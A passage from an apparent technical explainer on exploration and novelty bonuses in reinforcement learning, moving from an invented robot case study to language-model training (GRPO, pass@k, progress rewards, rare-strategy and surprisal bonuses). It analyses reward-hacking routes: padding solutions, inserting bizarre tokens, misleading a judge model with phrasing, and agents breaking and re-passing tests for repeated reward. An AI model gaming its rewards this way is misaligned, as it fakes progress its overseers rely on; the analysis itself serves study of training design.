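- the model's error on a fixed set of transitions, if the bonus depends on a model

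Looking at the hundred observations with the highest bonus is also worthwhile, because a television or a flickering counter is easy to recognise.

The first two baselines are a random policy, which shows how much reward and coverage the agent gets without learning, and an otherwise identical run without the bonus, which shows what the bonus adds. A third run uses a shuffled bonus, which adds amounts from the original run's log to the reward at random steps. If the shuffled bonus works as well as the real one, the agent isn't benefiting from what the bonus measures.

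| Failure | Sign in the logs | Run that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to noise | Bonus stays high in one place while error on the fixed set stops falling | Freeze the suspected source, or add a random screen elsewhere and see if the agent moves to it |
| Postponing the goal | Rollouts get longer and success falls while total reward rises | Continue from a saved policy with β = 0 |
| Detachment | The agent no longer visits a frontier it once reached | Start rollouts at the frontier and see if it finds new states |
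| Derailment | Rollouts towards a known frontier often end on the way | Run the same policy without random actions |
| Fixation on one area | Most visits fall in one region, often a different one in each run | Start rollouts in the neglected regions |
| Exhausted bonus | Raw bonus is near zero and the task score is flat | Reset the novelty record and continue |

### How many runs, and what to measure

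When rewards are rare, results vary widely between runs because one run may find the reward and another may never reach it. Suppose two equally good methods each succeed in half of their runs. With five runs each, their success rates will differ by at least 40 percentage points about 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent of the time with 20 runs each. Five runs are enough to rule out a clear failure, but choosing between two plausible methods takes about 20, with random seeds that were not used for tuning.

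The main measure should be the task reward or success rate at a point fixed in advance. Agent57's reported scores are the highest reached during training, which favours noisy results. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will overstate performance by about 8 points on average. The designer should also report the share of runs that ever found the reward, the experience this took, and coverage. It helps to plot each run separately, as Taïga and colleagues did for *Montezuma's Revenge*, because an average success rate of 50 per cent can mean that every run succeeds half the time or that half the runs always fail and the rest always succeed.

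### Reading a set of logs

In the following invented logs, a simulated robot has up to 500 steps to find the exit of a nine-room building and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Training uses γ = 0.99 and an RND bonus. The total in the last column is undiscounted.

| Training steps | Success | Rollout length | Weighted bonus per step | Rooms visited | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0% | 500 | 0.020 | 3 | 10.0 |
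| 10 million | 35% | 350 | 0.012 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 15 million | 60% | 240 | 0.011 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 20 million | 20% | 430 | 0.012 | 9 | 5.4 |

Between 15 and 20 million steps, total reward rises while success falls by two thirds. Detachment is unlikely because the robot has seen every room. Instead, it seems to be postponing the exit, since rollouts are longer and a steady bonus of 0.012 is worth up to 1.2, while leaving is worth 1. Novelty should have faded by now, but most of the bonus comes from one room, where a window looks out on changing traffic.

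The designer continues training from the policy saved at 15 million steps, with five runs per condition.

| Change | Success at 20 million steps | Weighted bonus per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.012 |
| β = 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Shuffled bonus | 25% | 0.012 |
| Window covered | 80% | 0.002 |

Removing the bonus restores success, so the bonus is causing the delay. The shuffled bonus does almost as much harm as the original, so a steady bonus is enough to keep the robot inside, whatever its source. Covering the window cuts the bonus to 0.002, which adds up to at most 0.2, and the robot leaves again.

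Setting β to zero from the start would be a mistake, however, because the robot never finds the exit in 20 new runs without a bonus. With the bonus and a covered window, it learns the task in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, the visit maps show that it spent nearly all its time in the west wing, so the designer's next test is to start some rollouts in the east.

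## Progress and diversity rewards in language-model training

Language models now often train on questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes a solution and receives a task reward if the final answer is right. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the question plus the text so far, and an action as adding one token (a word or part of a word). A complete answer is called a rollout.

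When a language model generates text, the next state is the old text with the new token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A badly designed bonus will reward a model solving a mathematics problem for writing unpredictable text, much as it would reward an agent for watching a television that shows random images.

### How training narrows a model's solutions

GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

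advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Two correct answers in the same group get the same advantage even if they use different methods, which favours whichever method the model already uses most.

Suppose a model uses a common correct method 60 per cent of the time and a rarer correct method 10 per cent of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. It computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to a score for each option. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the average update changes each score by the option's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.7, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.3. With a step size of 1, the common method's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the rarer method's by only 0.1 × 0.3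 = 0.03. The common method's probability rises to 67 per cent, while the rarer one's falls to 9.7 per cent even though it is always correct. Once every answer is correct, the advantages are all zero and the updates stop, but nothing restores the rarer method's lost probability.

### Pass@k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds, can reveal this loss. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest, so it scores 50 per cent at both k = 1 and k = 8. Another model has a 40 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so it scores 40 per cent at k = 1 but 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 per cent, at k = 8. The second model is more useful to anyone who can check eight answers and keep a correct one.

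Researchers usually sample more attempts than they need and calculate pass@k from the number that succeed. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 96 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 25 per cent straight into 1 − 0.75⁸ gives only 90 per cent, and that shortcut is too low on average.

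A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) describes earlier work on mathematics in which the original model caught up with the trained one in pass@k at large k. In that work, training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) reports a clearer loss. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@k, over values of k up to 64, fell from 0.131 to 0.116 after GRPO training.

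But pass@k can rise while the range of methods shrinks. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO meant to preserve variety. Average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 73.8 to 74.6 per cent. On AIME problems, the number of distinct methods per sampled solution fell from 0.100 to 0.096, and to 0.091 after four times as much training.

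### Variety of wording and variety of strategy

Hu, Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers apply the quadratic formula, but one writes out every step and the other simplifies at once. They use the same strategy even though they share few phrases. An answer that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 uses a different strategy.

Diversity of wording is easy to measure. One measure is the share of four-token sequences that don't repeat across a set of answers. Another is token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Both rise if the model learns to rephrase itself. Measuring diversity of strategy usually requires a second model that reads two solutions and judges whether they take the same approach.

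Counting different final answers can be even more misleading. When Punjwani and Goldblum trained a model with a very strong novelty bonus, it produced an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, up from 8.9 before training. Each problem has only one correct answer, so nearly all of these different answers were wrong.

### Rewarding progress through a solution

Checking only the final answer also means that a good first step earns nothing if a later step goes wrong. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give each step its own reward. They use a second policy, the prover, and ask how often it would reach the right answer if it took over at that point:

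progress = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

If a step raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, its progress reward is 0.2, even if the model later gets the answer wrong. A step that lowers the chance gets a negative reward. Training adds this progress reward, multiplied by a weight α, to the model's own chance of success after the step.

The formula has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a whole solution, the progress terms add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance of success at the start. If training credited each step with all the progress that came after it, as reinforcement learning normally does, the bonus would only repeat the task reward. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which adds information but loses the guarantee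 that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because a step can help the prover and hinder the model.

The model can't act as its own prover, because ordinary training already favours steps that raise the model's chance of success, and rewarding them again would only make the same update larger. Every step also earns about zero if the prover is so weak that it fails wherever it starts, or so strong that it always succeeds.

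One way to build a prover of moderate strength is to let the model try K times and keep the best attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For example, if p is 0.1 after a poor step and 0.2 after a good one, the prover's chances are 1 − 0.9^K and 1 − 0.8^K.

| Prover | Chance after the poor step | Chance after the good step | Difference |
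|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the two steps most clearly, and it also worked best in a search experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model. Provers don't have to be stronger than the model. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice even for a 9-billion-parameter model. A prover's chances of success must differ between the model's possible steps, and it must not rank those steps in the opposite order from the model.

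The experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models on school competition mathematics. Training with progress rewards gave over 7 per cent higher accuracy than training on final answers alone, and matched the accuracy of final-answer training with about a sixth as much data. Earlier automatic step rewards had improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 per cent. Progress rewards also improved pass@k for every k up to 128, while training on final answers made pass@k worse than it was before training at k = 64 and above.

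Rewarding the level of progress fails here much as it did with the robot that held its cup still. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the model for a strong prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

Estimating progress takes many samples. The researchers had the prover continue repeatedly from each point in many partial solutions, recorded how often it succeeded, and trained a network to predict this success rate. With 16 continuations from each point, a measured rise in success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.17, almost as large as the rise. The network can average out some of this noise because it learns from many similar steps.

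Progress rewards haven't become standard since then. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods still assign credit based on the results of complete solutions. They also cite evidence that step labels estimated from sampled continuations are often worse than labels from humans.

In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) try a substitute that needs no prover. When the model fails a question in every attempt, their method finds the partial solution the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from it in a later round. Uncertainty was only weakly correlated with a partial solution's actual chance of success (−0.23 across 600 partial solutions). On its own, restarting this way raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. It seems to have helped more when the researchers combined it with a novelty bonus, which provided more varied partial solutions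 to choose from.

### Rare final answers

The other approach rewards answers for being different, and differences in the final answer are the simplest to detect. Outcome-based exploration, which Song, Kempe and Munos proposed in 2025, rewards the model for final answers it has rarely given to a question. Length and phrasing have no direct effect on this bonus, as long as the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

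Wrong answers can also receive the bonus. With the usual visit-count formula, a wrong answer the model has never tried receives ten times the bonus of a correct answer it has already found 100 times. Restricting the bonus to correct answers would remove this problem but also most of the benefit. A typical mathematics question has only one correct answer, so every correct solution would receive the same bonus whatever its method. The bonus is therefore most useful while the model is still looking for its first correct answer. To guard against random guessing after that, the bonus has a small weight and shrinks each time the model repeats a wrong answer.

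### Strategies grouped by a judge model

Hu, Wang and colleagues reward rare strategies directly. For each question, the model writes eight solutions, and a larger language model sorts them by their main idea. If f solutions share a strategy, the method multiplies the advantage of each by

weight = 1/f^α

where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose six of the eight solutions use the quadratic formula, and five of those are correct. The seventh solution factors the equation correctly, and the eighth tries an unusual substitution and fails. GRPO gives each correct solution an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. With α = 1, the advantages become:

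| Solution | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Each correct use of the formula | 0.10 |
| Correct factoring | 0.58 |
| Failed use of the formula | −0.29 |
| Failed substitution | −1.73 |

Factoring now gets almost six times as much encouragement as a single use of the formula. But the weight also applies to wrong answers, so the failed substitution gets six times the penalty of the failed use of the formula. The method preserves rare strategies that work but discourages new ones that might fail at first. It has no effect when all eight solutions are correct, because every advantage is then zero.

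Odd phrasing can earn the reward if the judge mistakes it for a different strategy. A model might learn to describe an unusual method but then apply the formula. The judge is instructed to ignore small differences, and a separate program checks correctness, so a wrong answer can't gain by looking original. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can still put solutions in the wrong group, especially when strategies overlap.

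On the AIME problems, the method raised the average pass@k to 0.160, against 0.116 for ordinary GRPO. With another model, its lead over DAPO was smaller. It scored 0.217 against 0.201 on a set of very hard mathematics questions and 0.365 against 0.361 in physics.

The researchers also checked by hand how many known solution methods the model found for 20 AIME problems. The trained model found more than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the original found two. This is good evidence that the variety was real, but it doesn't show how much the reward for rare strategies contributed, because the comparison was with the original model.

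### Unusual internal representations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it, and a bonus can reward solutions whose numbers are unusual. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues introduced one such method, RepExp. Punjwani and Goldblum tested a bonus adapted from it, which averages the numbers over a whole solution, scales the result φ to length 1, and computes

r_bonus = √(φᵀ·Σ⁻¹·φ)

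where Σ is a matrix that records the directions of earlier correct solutions. If 99 earlier solutions all point in one direction, another in that direction earns 1/√100 = 0.1. A solution at right angles to them earns 1, and one halfway between earns 0.71. The bonus works like a visit count that also recognises similar solutions.

Averaging over tokens stops a solution from getting a larger bonus just because it is longer, but padding can still change the average. If the model adds a thousand tokens of unrelated text to a thousand-token solution, half of the average comes from the padding. Switching to another language or a strange tone might also move φ in a new direction without changing the mathematics. The bonus shrinks as the model repeats these changes, and Punjwani and Goldblum give it only for correct answers, but a padded solution with a correct answer can still receive it.

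*ExTra* uses a separate, smaller model to represent the text and rewards a correct solution for differing from the most similar earlier one. Its main contribution is to add this bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the bonus small. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, and four have a novelty bonus of 0.01 and the other four 0.02. Adding the bonus before the division would make the advantages −1 and +1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong, so a trivial difference in novelty would determine the whole update.

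With this bonus alone, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 4.0 points higher than with GRPO, and its pass@16 was 4.2 points higher. Adding the restarts from partial solutions brought the gains to 4.9 and 6.8 points.

### Surprise under a frozen model

A model's internal representations change during training, so an old solution can start to look new. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) avoid this by measuring novelty with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. They compute each token's surprisal (−log p) under this copy, then average the 100 highest values in the solution. Averaging over all the tokens wouldn't work because the solutions run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them routine.

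They compare this score s with the scores of the other correct solutions to the same question:

r_bonus = 0.1 × (s − average) / standard deviation

The fraction can't go above 2 or below −2, so the bonus stays between −0.2 and 0.2. Wrong answers get no bonus.

A hundred tokens is only 0.4 per cent of such a solution. A model could write an ordinary correct solution, insert a hundred bizarre tokens and earn the maximum. Length also helps, because a longer text has more chances to contain surprising tokens. If surprise follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the 100 most surprising tokens average 5.6 in a text of 10,000 tokens and 6.3 in one of 20,000, although the longer text is no more original. A trick never becomes less surprising to the frozen copy, but the comparison with other correct solutions limits the damage, because a strange phrase earns nothing once every correct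 solution contains it.

The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write longer calculations, but its tentative ideas fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution, and its backtracking from dead ends fell from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and tentative ideas partly recovered.

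On 100 olympiad-level problems, pass@32 was 29 per cent without the bonus and 36 per cent with it, while pass@1 barely changed (2.8 and 3.2 per cent). The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other model missed, but missed 9 that the other solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23 per cent of the time, so the gain is uncertain. Restored backtracking doesn't fully explain the gain, because only 3 of the 24 successful solutions to those 16 problems contained the recovery patterns that the researchers looked for.

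The bonus reduced accuracy on some of the puzzles. On one type, *Bridges*, accuracy was 79.5 per cent without the bonus and 46.0 per cent with it, although on another, *Pattern*, it rose from 53.5 to 66.7 per cent. Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one model.

### Training for pass@k directly

A designer who mainly wants a high pass@k can also make it the training objective, without measuring novelty. An answer receives credit only for improving on the best of the other attempts. If the task reward is 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability p, a correct answer receives (1 − p)^(k−1) on average, which is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. For k = 8, this is 0.48 on a question the model solves a tenth of the time and 0.008 on one it solves half the time. Training therefore gives more weight to hard questions and soon stops reinforcing the model's most common method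 on easier ones.

This objective gives all correct answers to a question the same expected credit, so neither strange wording nor a new strategy earns extra credit. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show that an earlier version of the method gives every answer a credit of zero or more, which makes training needlessly noisy. Subtracting a suitable baseline cut the variance of the updates by 77 per cent on one model. Pass@256 improved by 2.4 per cent on that model and by 5.2 per cent on another.

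### Keeping the explorer separate

All these methods train the same model to explore and to give good answers. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that this is risky for a language model, because the task reward covers only a small part of the model's knowledge. If training the model to explore damages its knowledge of history, a reward for correct mathematics won't reveal or repair the damage.

They train a separate explorer and then pass its best work to a student:

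1. Copy the starting model to make an explorer, and train it for 200 steps with a reward for correct answers plus an RND bonus, which it earns only when the answer is correct.
2. Keep solutions that are correct, finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops.
3. Keep only the shortest such solution to each problem, up to 500 in all.
4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, to imitate them.
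5. Train the student for another 100 steps on correct answers alone.

When the researchers also gave the explorer its bonus for wrong answers, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing what they call "novel garbage". Choosing the shortest correct solution also protects the student from any padding the explorer added to earn its bonus.

The table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

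| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO, 300 steps | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus in its reward | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| DAPO, 1,200 steps | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| One explorer, then a student | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| Several rounds of explorers and students | 51.8 | 83.0 |

One explorer and one student, trained for 300 steps in total, outperformed ordinary training with four times as many steps. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models. Adding the bonus directly to the reward lowered pass@1 for all three models, though only by about half a point. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following to below those of the starting model.

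The student seems to have learned strategies more than wording. The number of distinct methods per solution rose from 0.096 with DAPO to 0.120 with one round and 0.143 with several, while wording became less varied over the rounds as accuracy improved.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from novelty. The smallest bonus weight reported is 0.25, so the results don't include an explorer trained without a bonus but with its solutions filtered in the same way. Imitating short, correct solutions and then training again might help by itself. The full procedure scored 52.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 49.8 without the filter and 50.1 for DAPO, but the test has only 30 problems, so each gap is less than one problem. Replacing RND with the bonus adapted from RepExp gave an average of 48.1, and a bonus based on the nearest earlier solutions gave 47.4, so the choice of novelty measure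 mattered somewhat.

*ExTra* got good results by adding a novelty bonus directly to the training of the same starting model, so a direct bonus doesn't always hurt. The two studies differ in their novelty measures, batch sizes and baselines, and in where they add the bonus, which Punjwani and Goldblum put in the raw reward. A designer who wants to avoid separate models could first try a small bonus after normalisation, and test the result on skills that the task reward doesn't cover.

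### Agents that act over many steps

When a language model browses the web or runs code, its environment responds to its actions, so designers can again use familiar exploration rewards. They can reward the agent for opening a page it hasn't seen or for reaching a checkpoint, such as passing the first of several tests. The familiar problems with these rewards also return. A page with a changing advertisement can look new on every visit, and an agent that is rewarded for progress but not penalized for setbacks can break a test and pass it again for another reward.

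Zhai and colleagues tested a reward for new states on a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. They measured PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with a limit of T searches per attempt. More attempts can't make up for too few searches per attempt if the second search depends on the result of the first.

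After training with a plain task reward, the agent solved 81 per cent of these questions at least once in 64 attempts, up from 77 per cent. It solved five questions that the original model had not and failed one that the original had solved. With a single attempt per question, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original (33.5 against 36.3 per cent), so the benefit appeared only with repeated attempts. Training the model to imitate expert searches on the same questions lowered the 64-attempt figure to 73 per cent. These differences are small for a set of 100 questions, but they go against the earlier finding that the original model catches up when given many attempts.

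A second agent received the plain reward plus a bonus of 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of pages that no other attempt in the current batch had retrieved. It reached 78 per cent, but a memory conflict on the shared computers stopped its training after 700 of 1,000 steps. The agent without the bonus was also at 78 per cent after 850 steps and reached 81 per cent only at the end. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the bonus helped, but it doesn't show that the bonus did harm.

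The bonus's design gives other reasons to expect little from it. The agent could earn the bonus even when its answer was wrong. Each question came with ten short documents, eight of them irrelevant, and five searches could return 637 different sets of documents, so retrieving something new was easy. The original model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, which left little variety to add. Training also seems to have mostly changed how the agent reasoned about the documents it found, which did not affect the bonus.

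The task was also short. Both the original and the trained agent improved little after two searches, and the original agent succeeded in over a third of its single attempts. Exploration bonuses have helped most when an agent almost never finds the reward, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and this experiment didn't test that situation.

The evidence for checkpoints is more indirect. Maniparambil and colleagues gave partial reward for puzzle boards that matched part of the solution, but they did this both with and without the novelty bonus, so their comparison doesn't show what the partial reward contributed. For longer tasks such as research and planning, designers increasingly have a judge model score the work against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this approach. When they trained a model to write fiction using a fixed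 list, the judge's score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories didn't consistently improve in an outside comparison.

Adding one criterion at a time and having the judge compare pairs of stories worked better. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. A similar schedule might make checkpoint rewards harder for agents to exploit, but the experiments covered only fiction and answers to health questions.

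Setlur and colleagues' progress reward would avoid a fixed list of checkpoints, because it depends only on whether the prover is now more likely to finish the task. Estimating that chance requires restarting from the same point many times. This is easy with a partial mathematics solution, which is just text, but an agent that has already sent an email or changed a live database can't easily go back.
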